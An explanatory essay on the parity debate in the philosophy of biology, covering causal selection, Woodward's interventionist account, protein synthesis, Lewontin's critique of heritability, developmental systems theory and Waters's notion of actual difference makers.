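# Actual difference makers, causal specificity and the parity debate over genes

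## Causes, background conditions and how a cell makes a protein

The parity debate is a dispute in the philosophy of biology about whether genes deserve a special place among the causes of an organism's traits. Both sides agree that genes matter and that many other things do too. An embryo with a full set of genes but no oxygen, nutrients or working cell machinery does not develop. Yet biologists speak of "the gene for" a disease and hardly ever speak of oxygen that way. Defenders of the parity thesis hold that no causal role in development sets genes apart in principle from the other necessary factors. Their opponents look for something in the causal facts, rather than in biologists' habits, that would justify the emphasis on genes. They have mostly proposed that genes are what actually differs between the organisms under study, or that genes have causal specificity, which means roughly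 that many different states of a gene map onto many different states of its product. The same question arises for other systems with many necessary parts, including language models, whose output depends on what the network has learned, on the prompt and on the training data.

### Mill's problem

The difficulty is older than genetics. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, pointed out that an event rarely follows from one condition alone. When a man slips on a ladder and falls to his death, people say that the slip killed him and leave out his weight, although the fall required both. Mill concluded that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that there is no scientific basis for singling out one of them. As Ross recounts in *Explanation in Biology* (2024), Mill thought the choice "capricious", and the twentieth-century philosopher David Lewis thought it "invidious".

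Philosophers now usually illustrate the problem with a fire. Someone strikes a match and a barn burns down. The fire would not have happened without the match or without oxygen, yet people call only the match the cause.

That verdict conflates the question of whether a factor is a cause at all with the question of whether anything justifies singling it out. Singling out, or causal selection, means picking some of the known causes of an effect as "the" causes and leaving the rest as background conditions. Woodward argues in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that the two questions need separate answers, partly because a person must already regard several factors as relevant before preferring one.

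Some psychologists disagree. Morris and colleagues, whom Woodward quotes, propose a single mental process that gives every factor a graded causal rating: zero for the colour of a camper's shirt, a small rating for the oxygen, a large one for the match. Woodward replies with cases where two candidate causes compete. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first, so her throw broke the bottle and his did not. Which of them throws rocks more often seems to make no difference. In experiments with simulated collisions, unpublished when Woodward wrote, participants likewise rated the winning cause at the top of the scale and the losing one at zero, whatever the base rates. People's choice between a match and oxygen as the cause of a fire does depend on how common each is, so it looks like a different kind of judgement. This is limited evidence about how minds work, but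 the distinction between identifying causes and selecting among them doesn't depend on the psychology. Without it, the debate over genes would be hard to state, since both sides agree that genes and the other factors are all causes.

### What it takes to be a cause

James Woodward's interventionist account, developed at length in *Making Things Happen* (2003), addresses whether something is a cause at all. In Ross's wording, X is a cause of Y if intervening on X and changing it, in background conditions B, would lead to a change in Y.

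X and Y are variables, which stand for properties that can take different values. For example, a gene variant may be present or absent, and a guinea pig's coat may be brown, grey or black.

An intervention is an idealised experiment on one variable. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, defines an intervention on X with respect to Y as a process that changes X directly and changes Y, if at all, only through the change in X. The process must also not be correlated with other causes of Y. For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, so the reading predicts storms well. Lowering the pressure over a region would change both, but it would not be an intervention on the reading with respect to the storm, because pressure affects the storm without going through the reading. Turning the needle by hand would be an intervention, and it would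 not change the weather, so the reading is not a cause of the storm.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention has no essential connection with human action. Ross gives the example of the moon, which causes the tides although nobody can move it. It is enough that theory and evidence tell us what would happen if it did move.

The account also needs invariance, the range of changes over which a causal relationship continues to hold. Woodward requires that the relationship hold under at least some interventions on its own variables. The correlation between barometer readings and storms holds under many changes to other variables, but it breaks when someone intervenes on the barometer. A relationship can meet this requirement without being a universal law. Mendel's law of segregation, by which half of an organism's sex cells carry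 one member of a gene pair and half carry the other, can have exceptions and still explain, because it only needs to hold under some suitable interventions.

Invariance comes in degrees, and a causal link may depend heavily on background conditions. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes Samantha, whose genes are connected with her literacy only because her society is racist. While the racism lasts, intervening on the genes would presumably change her literacy, so Woodward's definition would count them as a cause, though one that holds only in a very narrow range of conditions.

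Now the fire. Pearl, in *Sufficient Causes*, writes it with three variables: F for fire, M for match and OX for oxygen. Let each be 1 when the thing is present and 0 when it is absent. If a fire needs both, and needs nothing else that is missing, then

F = M × OX.

When the match is struck and oxygen is present, F = 1. Setting M to 0 while leaving the oxygen alone changes F to 0, so the match is a cause. Setting OX to 0 while the match is struck also changes F to 0, so the oxygen is a cause by the same test. Whichever of the two is not being tested belongs to the background conditions B, and nothing in the equation makes either one background by nature.

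The definition therefore supports Mill's view on the first question but leaves the second open, and Mill was probably too pessimistic about the second. Pearl compares the match and the oxygen by their probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding a factor would produce a fire in a situation that has neither the factor nor a fire. In an example with invented figures, oxygen is present 99% of the time, someone strikes a match 1% of the time, and the two are independent. Adding a match then produces a fire with probability 0.99, because oxygen is almost always present already, while adding oxygen does so with probability 0.01. The two factors play the same role in the equation, and their probabilities of sufficiency differ only because oxygen is present far more often than a match is struck.

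People's choices follow patterns of this kind. Woodward reports experiments by Icard and colleagues in which participants favour the rarer of two factors, or the one that breaks a rule, when the effect needs both. In one story, a staff member who is allowed to take pens and a professor who is not each take one, and the secretary runs out. Participants rate the professor's action as the stronger cause. But when either factor alone would have been enough, people favour the more normal one. Cheng and Novick found in 1991 that people do not call a factor a cause if it is always present, which is why Woodward prefers dry leaves to oxygen in the standard example.

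This is good evidence against calling the selection of causes "capricious", but it doesn't settle much about genes. A selection can be perfectly regular and still reflect something other than the causal structure, such as an office rule about pens, which plays no part in how pens run out. The experiments also concern simple everyday stories, and Woodward explicitly leaves selection in science aside.

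Whether a background condition passes Woodward's test depends on which values of the effect are in question. Oxygen passed in the fire example, where the values were "fire" and "no fire". It fails when the values are the coat colours of a living guinea pig, because cutting off the oxygen affects whether the animal lives but not whether a living one is brown or grey. Ross therefore excludes oxygen as an explanation of coat colour, but keeps a gene that would have produced another colour had it been different.

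### From DNA to protein

A recurring example in the debate is how a cell uses a gene to make a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are small molecules of twenty standard kinds. Their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it can do. DNA consists of two strands, each a sequence of the bases A, C, G and T. An A on one strand pairs with a T on the other, and a C pairs with a G.

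In the first stage, transcription, an enzyme called RNA polymerase binds to the promoter, a stretch of DNA near the start of the gene. It separates the strands and moves along one of them, building a chain of RNA whose bases pair with those of the DNA. (RNA has the base U where DNA has T.) The finished chain is called the primary transcript.

Eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi, keep their DNA in a cell nucleus. Their cells process the primary transcript of a protein-coding gene before using it. In splicing, a large complex of RNA and protein called the spliceosome cuts stretches out of the transcript and joins up the rest. The remaining pieces can often be joined in more than one combination, so a single gene can yield several proteins. Which combination the cell makes depends partly on which regulatory proteins are present. The cell also protects both ends of the molecule, and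 the finished messenger RNA, or mRNA, leaves the nucleus.

The cell then reads the mRNA in groups of three bases, called codons. Four bases give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons, of which 61 stand for amino acids and three mark the end of the chain. Since 61 codons code for twenty amino acids, some changes in the DNA leave the protein unchanged. Others alter it, as in sickle cell disease, where a single changed base turns the codon GAG into GUG and puts valine in place of glutamic acid in one of the chains of haemoglobin.

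Transfer RNA, or tRNA, brings the amino acid that matches each codon. It is a small molecule with three bases at one end that pair with a codon and an attachment point for an amino acid at the other. A family of enzymes, the aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases, loads each kind of tRNA with the right amino acid. The protein's sequence depends heavily on these enzymes, because a tRNA pairs with a codon regardless of which amino acid it carries. When chemists converted the amino acid cysteine into alanine after an enzyme had loaded it onto its tRNA, alanine ended up in the protein at the codons for cysteine.

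The ribosome, a large particle of RNA and protein, assembles the amino acid chain. It holds the mRNA, binds the tRNA that fits the current codon, links its amino acid to the growing chain and moves three bases along the mRNA. At a stop codon it releases the chain, which folds into a working protein, often with help from other proteins.

Bacteria do all this with fewer parts. They have no nucleus, so ribosomes can start on an mRNA while the polymerase is still making the rest of it, and they generally do not splice the transcripts of protein-coding genes. They have only one RNA polymerase, with five subunits and a sigma factor, a protein that helps it bind to the promoter. Eukaryotes have three polymerases of ten or more subunits each, according to OpenStax's chapter *Eukaryotic Transcription* (2018). Polymerase II transcribes the protein-coding genes, and it can start only after other proteins,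 the transcription factors, have assembled at the promoter. Further proteins that bind elsewhere on the DNA raise or lower the rate of transcription. The DNA is wound around clusters of eight histone proteins, with 146 bases to each cluster, and a special complex has to move the histones out of the polymerase's way and put them back afterwards. Both kinds of cell translate codons in much the same way. Splicing is the difference that matters most to the debate, because in eukaryotes something besides the gene's DNA sequence helps determine the order of the amino acids.

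Each of these parts seems to be a cause of the protein on Woodward's definition, and for the polymerase this can be tested with α-amanitin, a toxin that the death cap and some other *Amanita* mushrooms produce. The toxin stops polymerase II from moving along the DNA, so the cell no longer makes mRNA from its protein-coding genes. The dose matters because the toxin also acts, more weakly, on polymerase III, which makes tRNA. A high dose would therefore reduce the amount of protein by a second route and would not count as an intervention on polymerase II with respect to protein. A low dose comes much closer. Without new mRNA, the cell eventually stops making the protein, just as it would if someone deleted the gene.

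DNA, polymerase, splicing machinery, loading enzymes and ribosomes therefore all belong on the list of causes. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* describes the remaining dispute as one over which causal variables biologists should systematically privilege in their explanations, and on what grounds. Does something in the way a cell makes a protein set DNA apart from the other causes, or does it stand out only because biologists happen to focus on it?

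## The parity objection to gene-centred biology, 1958 to 2001

Francis Crick proposed an answer to that question in a lecture in London on 19 September 1957, when biologists still knew little about the machinery. Cobb (2017), in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, ranks the lecture among the most significant in the history of biology. Crick's answer was narrow, and defenders of parity later objected less to it than to what biologists built on it.

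### Crick's two principles

Crick wanted to know how a cell puts amino acids in the right order. In *On Protein Synthesis*, a lecture published in 1958, he quotes the biochemist A. L. Dounce on why enzymes can't do this by themselves. Enzymes are also proteins, so if each protein needed its own enzymes to order its amino acids, those enzymes would need further enzymes, and so on without end. A template stops the regress because the same few enzymes can then build any protein for which the cell has a template.

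Crick separated the flow of energy and matter in protein synthesis from the flow of information, by which he meant the specification of the amino acid sequence. According to his sequence hypothesis, the specificity of a piece of nucleic acid (DNA or RNA) lies solely in the order of its bases, which is a code for the amino acid sequence of a particular protein. According to his central dogma, information can pass from nucleic acid to nucleic acid and perhaps from nucleic acid to protein, but once it is in a protein it can't get out again.

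He called the direct evidence for both principles "negligible". His best evidence came from tobacco mosaic virus, which consists of RNA and protein. Fraenkel-Conrat had taken the virus apart and combined the RNA of one strain with the protein of another. Plants infected with the hybrid produced new virus closely resembling the strain that had supplied the RNA. If that strain's protein lacked the amino acid histidine, so did the new virus's protein, although the plant had never been in contact with protein from the RNA's source strain. This comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, since only the viral RNA and protein differ between the trials, and the type of virus produced depends on the RNA.

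Crick also inferred from these principles that the protein in the particles now known as ribosomes had no significant role in determining sequence and merely supported and protected the RNA template. He mistakenly thought that each particle contained its own template, but a ribosome translates whatever mRNA it binds. If anything, this correction helps his case, because it means that the ribosome has even less influence on which protein is made.

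In 1970 Howard Temin and others reported that some tumour viruses make DNA from an RNA template, and *Nature* ran an unsigned article headed "Central dogma reversed". Crick (1970), in *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology*, replied that the dogma had not been reversed. There are nine possible transfers of sequence among DNA, RNA and protein, counting transfers from each kind of molecule to itself. The dogma excludes only the three that start from protein, so it had always allowed transfer from RNA to DNA. Crick added that the dogma does not cover what the transfer machinery is made of or what controls how fast it works. He also pointed out that people kept confusing it with the sequence hypothesis, which is the positive claim that nucleic acid specifies protein.

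Both principles concern the order of units in a chain. They don't cover height, eye colour or disease, and Crick even set aside protein folding, assuming that it follows from the sequence. Marcel Weber, a philosopher of biology, later read the principles as claims about actual difference makers and asked whether causal specificity could extend them.

Biologists soon went beyond describing sequences and spoke of a genetic program for building the organism and of genes carrying information for its traits. In *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (2017), Weber lists the contrasts that came with this language: information-bearing molecules versus the machinery that expresses the information, and a program versus the parts that execute it. Defenders of parity rejected these contrasts.

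### Lewontin on variance and causes

One way to defend the emphasis on genes is to measure how much they contribute to traits. Geneticists measure something similar, heritability, which is the share of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. People often take a high figure to mean that the trait is mostly due to genes. The evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked this inference in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, count the paper among his arguments against biological determinism.

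Lewontin begins with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count the bricks each has laid. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, we can't determine who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Genes and environment work together in the second way, so it makes no sense to credit so many inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment.

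Geneticists therefore ask a different question. They take a population and divide up the deviations from its average:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Here Y is one individual's height, m is the average height in the population, G is the average for everyone with that individual's genotype (genetic make-up), and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction, the part of the individual's deviation from m that adding the effects of G and E doesn't account for, and e is random error. The analysis of variance divides the total variation among these terms.

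Lewontin's complaint is that G and E are averages over whichever environments and genotypes the population happens to contain. He makes the point with graphs, but numbers show it just as well. Suppose a plant comes in two equally common genotypes, A and B, which grow to these heights in centimetres:

| | 10 °C | 15 °C | 25 °C | 30 °C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 20 | 22 | 28 | 30 | 25 |
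| Genotype B | 10 | 12 | 38 | 40 | 25 |

The figures are invented. A row like these, which gives the outcome for one genotype in each environment, is a norm of reaction.

In a hypothetical cool valley, half the plants of each genotype grow at 10 °C and half at 15 °C. The average height is 16 cm. Genotype A averages 21 cm and genotype B averages 11 cm, so each is 5 cm from the overall average and the genetic variance is 5² = 25. Plants average 15 cm at one temperature and 17 cm at the other, so the variance for temperature is 1. There is no interaction, because A is 10 cm taller than B at both temperatures. Genes account for 25/26 of the variance, or 96%.

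If the plants are instead spread evenly over all four temperatures, both genotypes average 25 cm, so the genetic variance is zero. Temperature accounts for 82 of the total variance of 107, and the interaction between genotype and temperature accounts for the other 25. The genetic share falls from 96% to zero, even though every plant still responds to its genes and its temperature as it did before.

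Giving everyone the same genes would not necessarily reduce the total variance by the amount of the genetic variance. Lewontin found that the psychologist Arthur Jensen, in his work on IQ, had assumed it would. In the example, the genetic variance is zero, but sowing only genotype B would raise the total variance from 107 to 197, because B responds more strongly to temperature than A does.

Genetic variance may be small either because the genes have little effect on the trait or because everyone in the population has the same version of an important gene. High genetic variance may reflect a causal route that nobody would describe as genetic. Lewontin imagines one that runs from a biochemical pathway to skin colour, to discrimination in hiring, and then to low income. Economic success would then count as heritable in an analysis of variance. The case resembles Samantha's literacy in a racist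 society.

The one exception is when the difference between genotypes is the same in every environment. The averages then don't depend on the mix, and the analysis does recover the underlying relationship. Lewontin saw little reason to expect such a constant difference. He redrew data from Dobzhansky and Spassky on how well fruit fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome survive at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few versions did badly at all three temperatures, but the lines for most of the others rose and fell with temperature and crossed each other.

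This is a good argument against using heritability to rank causes. It gives no advantage to the environment, whose share of the variation is just as specific to a population, and it doesn't show that genes and temperature play the same role. It also doesn't count against Crick's view. Warming a bacterium may change how much of a protein it makes, but it hardly changes which amino acid sequence a given gene yields, so there is little of the interaction that makes it hard to divide height between genes and environment. The argument also allows claims about a particular population. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that one factor may be responsible for more of the variation in a population than another, although neither is more responsible in a single case. Waters later defined actual difference makers relative to a population.

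### Developmental systems theory

Susan Oyama gave the parity objection a much wider target in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985). Ontogeny is the development of an individual, and her title reflects her view that developmental information arises as the organism develops rather than existing in the genes beforehand. She proposes a view of causality that "gives formative weight to all necessary influences", because none of them alone suffices for any property of the outcome (quoted in Stegmann 2012, *Varieties of Parity*).

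Oyama's premise is true and nearly everyone accepts it, but it doesn't determine how much weight each influence should get or whether all influences play the same kind of causal role. It would be unfair to attribute to her the view that all factors are equally important in every analysis, since she later wrote that parity doesn't imply this.

The philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray turned her critique into a positive programme in 1994. They borrowed the name developmental systems theory, which *Developmental Systems Theory* (2015) traces to a book on developmental psychology by Donald Ford and Richard Lerner. On their view, an organism inherits all the resources for its development that reliably recur in each generation. These include genes, but also the membranes and organelles in the egg, the chemical gradients by which cells detect their position, chemical marks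 on the DNA such as methylation, microbes that parents pass on, songs that young birds learn from their parents, and places to live.

Parents produce some of these resources, while others merely persist. Griffiths and Gray compare birds that build a nest, birds that maintain one from an earlier generation, and birds that nest in existing tree holes. They think all three cases may call for an evolutionary explanation of how the nest fits into the rest of the system. A lineage whose young imprint on a better habitat could outcompete another with the same genes.

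Developmental systems theory conflicts with the textbook definition of evolution as change in gene frequencies. In *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, Griffiths and Gray trace that definition to the presumption that the mechanism of inheritance is genetic. *Cycles of Contingency* (2001), which they edited with Oyama, collected work on the approach, including their chapter *Darwinism and developmental systems*.

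How much this weakens the case for genes depends on what counts as inheritance. Griffiths and Gray use "replicator" for anything that development reliably replicates. Weber and Stegmann object that this lumps together processes that have little in common. Weber reserves "hereditary replication" for copying in which a change to the copied factor passes to later generations and makes a difference to the trait. DNA meets this condition, but cell organelles and chemical gradients mostly don't, because disturbing a gradient in one embryo doesn't change the gradient in its offspring.

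A few factors other than DNA sequence pass Weber's test. Stegmann cites heritable changes in the symmetry of flowers, the eye colour of fruit flies and a set of traits in mice, all of which involve changes in how genes are marked or packaged, not in their sequence. So the theory is right that inheritance isn't confined to DNA sequence, but far fewer resources are inherited in the strict sense than it originally listed.

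The claim that genes control development is harder to defend. In fruit flies, the gene *eyeless* triggers a cascade of about 2,500 other genes that the eye needs, and biologists call it a master control gene. But temperature determines whether a turtle embryo becomes male or female, and the presence of predators changes the body form of water fleas. Biologists who use "control" this way seem to mean having a large effect on the course of development, and in that sense the environment controls development too.

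### Exchanging source and channel

Griffiths and Gray argued in 1994 that the mathematical theory of communication gives no support to the idea that information distinguishes genes from environmental causes. Information had seemed a safer way to draw this distinction because people describe genes as a code, but not environmental causes such as the weather.

Claude Shannon published that theory in 1948. It deals with a source that produces messages and a channel that carries them to a receiver. Uncertainty about a variable X is its entropy,

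H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each value and the sum runs over all of them. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with four equally likely values has 2 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

If the plants in the earlier example are all kept at 10 °C, and genotypes A and B are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about a plant's genotype. Measuring the plant's height removes all of that uncertainty, because A plants are 20 cm tall and B plants are 10 cm tall. Genotype is the source here, and the constant temperature is part of the channel.

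Suppose instead that we grow only genotype A, and that each of the four temperatures is equally likely. There are 2 bits of uncertainty about the temperature, and measuring the plant removes those too. Temperature is now the source and genotype is part of the channel, but the mathematics is the same in both cases.

Bergstrom and Rosvall (2011), in *The transmission sense of information*, illustrate the point with a television. For someone watching football, the broadcast is the signal, and a crow on the aerial is interference. A repairman tunes the set to a fixed test pattern to find out what is disturbing reception, so for him the disturbance is the signal and the known pattern is part of the channel. Griffiths and his fellow philosopher Kim Sterelny concluded in 1999 that the distinction between signal and channel is "a fact about our interests". If so, biologists can't use Shannon information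 to show that genes send a message which the environment only helps to deliver.

That conclusion seems right for mutual information, but genes and environment can still carry different amounts of it. In the example, temperature carries 2 bits and genotype carries 1. These figures are weak evidence about plants in general, because they result from listing four temperatures and two genotypes.

Mutual information is also a poor measure of what Crick meant by "information". It is symmetric, so I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X), and a protein's sequence carries as much information about the gene as the gene does about the protein. But the central dogma is a claim about the direction in which information passes. A defender of genes can therefore accept that source and channel are interchangeable and reply that biologists meant another kind of information.

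In reply to the parity objection, Bergstrom and Rosvall argue that philosophers took a measure of correlation from Shannon and left out his actual subject, how to package information for transport. On their definition, something conveys information if its function is to reduce an observer's uncertainty by virtue of its sequence. They are concerned with transport from parents to offspring. DNA is very well suited to this because it stores a great deal of information in a small space, is easy to copy, can be extended indefinitely and is chemically stable. Their account excludes air temperature because organisms don't transmit it.

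In their reply, Bergstrom and Rosvall concede that there is a good case for parity within development, as opposed to between generations. They also count methylation as a carrier of information and say they are not trying to single out genes alone. They have a strong answer to the question of what DNA is for, but the parity debate is mostly about what DNA does as an embryo develops.

### What the parity thesis claims

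By this point "parity" covered several different claims (Stegmann distinguishes seven), and in much of the early dispute people attacked one claim while their opponents defended another.

The weakest form of the parity objection is interactionism, the view, shared by both sides, that genes and other factors are all necessary for development. Oyama's remark about necessary influences can be read this way.

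Causal indistinctness is the far stronger claim that genes and other factors don't differ at all in what they contribute. This is false for the process in the previous section, where the DNA provides a pattern of bases and RNA polymerase joins new units together. Griffiths and Robin Knight dismissed it in 1998 as a "strawman" version of their view. They instead denied that such differences justify a sweeping division of development into two kinds of factor, with genes alone carrying information, replicating, and controlling everything else.

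A third reading, which Stegmann calls Millean parity, applies Mill's view of causes to biology. On this view, DNA and polymerase do different things, but neither ranks above the other as a cause. Lisa Gannett, a philosopher of biology, went further, arguing in 1999 that practical interests, such as the search for treatments and the professional interests of geneticists, determine which factors people single out. Stegmann replies with the example of DNA copying. The cell needs both the enzyme and the template to add any base at all. But the enzyme joins all four bases alike, so the addition of A rather than another base depends on the template having a T at that position. People's interests may affect what they choose to explain, but once they have chosen this contrast, those interests don't determine what explains it.

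Another version considers roles one at a time and holds that for everything a gene does, something other than a gene also does it somewhere. There is a fair amount of truth in this, since splicing factors influence the sequence of RNA, methylation passes between generations, and some RNA molecules act as enzymes. The converse, that genes somewhere do everything other factors do, is false, because only proteins carry out certain reactions, such as attaching methyl groups. Weber lists eighteen roles of DNA and concludes that the combination is unique to DNA, even if most of the individual roles aren't. That seems correct, but it is a weak reason to privilege DNA, because many other molecules probably have a unique combination of roles too.

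The most useful version of the parity objection is a demand for consistency. Griffiths argued that any defensible definition of information that fits genes will fit some other developmental factors equally well. The same demand can be extended to any criterion. Someone who singles out genes because they are necessary, or because traits vary with them, or because they are inherited, must also single out every other factor that meets that criterion.

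Understood in this way, parity is a challenge rather than a sweeping claim about the nature of causes. An opponent could meet it by finding one defensible criterion that genes pass and other factors fail. Repeated failures to find one are evidence that none exists, but they can't prove it.

### The early replies

Kenneth Schaffner, a philosopher of biology and medicine, did not try to find such a criterion. In 1998 he granted that genes and other molecules are causally on a par as "severally necessary and jointly sufficient conditions" for traits. Weber counts him among those who accept that the causes themselves are on a par but defend focusing on genes as a good research strategy.

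This is a sensible defence of laboratory practice, since genes are relatively easy to alter one at a time, and altering them has taught biologists a great deal about the rest of the cell. But it concedes the philosophical point, and it would lose its force if another approach proved more productive. It also doesn't explain why working on genes has been so successful. The reason may be something in their causal role, which is what the dispute was about.

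The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith (2000) argued that genes carry information in a richer sense than correlation, because natural selection gives them meaning. A gene has its sequence because of the effects that sequence had in earlier organisms, much as an engineer's drawing has its form because of what the engineer wanted to build. He also compared genes to symbols, because there is no necessary connection between a gene's form and its effects.

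Unlike Shannon's measure, this account has a direction. The genes are there because of the traits they produce, so the genes represent the traits and not the other way round. The account also allows for error, because a message can be wrong but a correlation can't. Smoke from something other than a fire, for example, doesn't misrepresent a fire.

In *Genetic Information*, a 2001 reply, Griffiths objected that many non-genetic factors satisfy the selection-based account of genetic information equally well, so applying it consistently means treating them as carriers of information too. For instance, selection has shaped the contents of an egg for their effects on the embryo.

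Griffiths's argument succeeds if the aim is to single out genes and nothing else. But Stegmann points out that selected information still excludes nearly all of the external environment, a consequence he thinks people rarely notice. Seasons and air temperature, for example, affect development but did not evolve because of those effects. Selected information does include some non-genetic parts of the organism, though some variants are stricter. One that also requires the link between the factor and the trait to be arbitrary, for instance, excludes the microbes that parents pass on.

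Maynard Smith gets this result by basing the difference on past selection. If a chemist synthesises a random stretch of DNA and inserts it into a bacterium behind a working promoter, the cell will transcribe it by the same steps as its other genes, although selection has never acted on the sequence. If the stretch lacks selected information, selected information can't be what distinguishes DNA from polymerase in making that RNA. The account explains why organisms have the genes they have, but leaves open what genes do that other causes don't.

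In 2000 Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, argued more narrowly that the idea of a genetic code helps explain protein synthesis and nothing else. Protein synthesis resembles human symbol systems in specific ways that other developmental processes don't, which explains why biologists find it natural to speak of coding. In his view, genes code for amino acid sequences but not for eyes or diseases, because what happens after a protein is made depends on its surroundings at every step.

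This reply has the best biological support of the three. The match between a codon and its amino acid depends on a separate set of molecules, as the experiment with altered tRNA showed, and nothing comparable connects a gene with the shape of a nose. The reply also returns the claim to roughly where Crick had left it in 1958. But it gives up everything that made talk of genetic programs exciting, including most talk of a "gene for" a trait. Stegmann adds that Godfrey-Smith meant to explain why scientists are drawn to this language, not to present the resemblances as a kind of information that genes possess.

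Even the restricted claim needs further defence, because the enzymes that load tRNA also help determine the amino acid sequence. But a bacterium uses the same set of loading enzymes for all its proteins, while the mRNA differs from one protein to the next. Waters based his reply to the parity thesis on this contrast.

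## Waters on actual difference makers, 2007 to 2012

In *Causes that Make a Difference* (2007), the philosopher of biology C. Kenneth Waters grants the parity objection's premise that the rest of the cell is as necessary as the genes, even for the amino acid sequence of a protein. But he denies that only interests or biases could lead anyone to call some of these factors causes and the others background. He thinks the difference between causes and background is ontological, meaning that it lies in the causes themselves, and he offers it both as a solution to Mill's problem and as a reply to the parity thesis.

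Weber (2006), in *The Central Dogma as a Thesis of Causal Specificity*, illustrates the idea with a box of matches. All of them are dry, contain sulphur and are exposed to oxygen, but only one lights, because someone struck it. Oxygen can't explain why only that match lights, since all of them are exposed to it.

### The two definitions

Waters' definitions, as Weber restates them, build on Woodward's account of causation. X is *the* actual difference maker with respect to Y in a population p if and only if:

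1. X causes Y in Woodward's sense.
2. Y differs among the individuals in p.
3. The causal relationship between X and Y is invariant with respect to the other things that vary in p.
4. The variation in X fully accounts for the variation in Y.

"Fully accounts" has three parts:

- (a) Individuals with the same X have the same Y.
- (b) If an intervention gave everyone in p the X value that one of them already has, Y would no longer differ among them.
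- (c) There is no other variable Z for which giving some individuals a Z value that someone in p already has would change Y in p.

The words "already has" rule out oxygen as an actual difference maker for wing length. A fly would have no wings if it had no oxygen, but no fly in the population lives without oxygen, so the definition doesn't allow that change.

Waters also defines a weaker notion for cases with several such causes. X is *an* actual difference maker if it causes Y, Y varies, and the relationship holds over at least part of the range of values that other variables take in p. The variation in X must also "partially account" for the variation in Y, which it does if giving one or more individuals an X value already found in p would change Y in p. A cause that meets neither definition is a potential difference maker.

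An example with invented figures compares two small stocks of fruit flies. One gene comes in two alleles (versions), L and S, and each fly has two copies of the same allele. In the mixed stock, some flies have L and others have S, and all grow up at the same temperature. In the pure stock, every fly has L, but half grow up in a warmer room.

| Stock | Flies | Allele | Temperature | Wing length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
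| Mixed | 50 | L | 18 °C | 2.6 mm |
| Mixed | 50 | S | 18 °C | 2.3 mm |
| Pure | 50 | L | 18 °C | 2.6 mm |
| Pure | 50 | L | 28 °C | 2.3 mm |

In the mixed stock, the allele is *the* actual difference maker. Flies with the same allele have the same wing length, and giving every fly L would make all the wings 2.6 mm long. Temperature is also a cause of wing length, since warming the L flies would shorten their wings. But all the flies in this stock grow up at 18 °C, so temperature does not vary among them and is only a potential difference maker.

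In the pure stock it is the other way round. Temperature is the actual difference maker and the allele is a potential one.

When the two stocks are pooled, some flies with L have long wings and some have short ones, so the allele no longer fully accounts for the variation. Temperature doesn't either, because the flies at 18 °C also have wings of both lengths. Giving every fly L would lengthen the wings of only the 50 S flies, and moving every fly to 18 °C would lengthen the wings of only the 50 warm ones. So each factor is *an* actual difference maker, but neither is *the* actual difference maker, and the definitions don't rank them.

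Temperature doesn't stop the allele from passing (a) and (b) in the mixed stock, but part (c) still matters when other causes cancel out. Suppose half the flies of each allele in the mixed stock get less food, which shortens their wings by 0.1 mm, but also live in less crowded bottles, which lengthens them by 0.1 mm. The wing lengths are exactly as in the table, so the allele still passes (a) and (b). But giving the underfed flies the normal amount of food would lengthen their wings. Part (c) catches this effect of food, which the less crowded bottles hide.

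Waters' own example is eye colour in the fruit fly experiments of classical genetics. A fly needs many genes, a great deal of cell machinery and a tolerable environment to have coloured eyes, and changing any of these might change the colour. In the experimental population, however, only one gene varied in a way that affected eye colour. Its different alleles explained all the variation in colour, so that gene was the actual difference maker.

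This fits how geneticists have long used the word "gene". According to *The Organism as a System*, a critique of gene-centred biology, a "gene for blue eyes" is whatever is passed between generations and reliably correlates with a difference in eye colour among otherwise similar individuals. People easily slip from this to the idea that the gene produces the blue eyes. A good test for this mistake, from *The differential view of genotype–phenotype relationships*, is to ask whether we should call a gene a "life gene" because a mutation in it is lethal.

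The relativity to a population also predates Waters. *Explanation and Causation in Genetics*, a dissertation, defines a trait as genetic if genetic differences account for the differences in that trait between individuals in the actual population. Waters' contribution was to spell out "account for" in terms of interventions and to use it against the parity thesis.

### Bacteria and the problem of varying intermediates

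Protein synthesis in bacteria is the best case for Waters's view. In the first stage, transcription, the population is all the mRNA molecules in a cell, and the effect is their base sequence. A bacterium makes many different mRNAs, all with the same kind of polymerase. Swapping one copy of the polymerase for another wouldn't alter the sequence, but swapping the stretch of DNA would. If every polymerase were transcribing the same stretch of DNA, all the mRNAs would be the same. The DNA sequence is therefore the actual difference maker for mRNA sequence.

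In translation, the population is the cell's proteins and the effect is their amino acid sequence. The ribosomes are interchangeable, and every ribosome draws on the same pool of loaded tRNAs. The mRNA differs from one protein to the next, so it is the actual difference maker with respect to protein. (Polymerases and ribosomes make occasional mistakes, so "fully accounts" has to mean "very nearly".)

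A change in the loading enzymes would change the proteins too, as the experiment with converted cysteine showed. On Waters' view, the enzymes are therefore causes, but only potential difference makers within an ordinary bacterium. This distinction is a much better reply to the parity thesis than pointing out that DNA is necessary, because it identifies a real difference between DNA and the enzymes.

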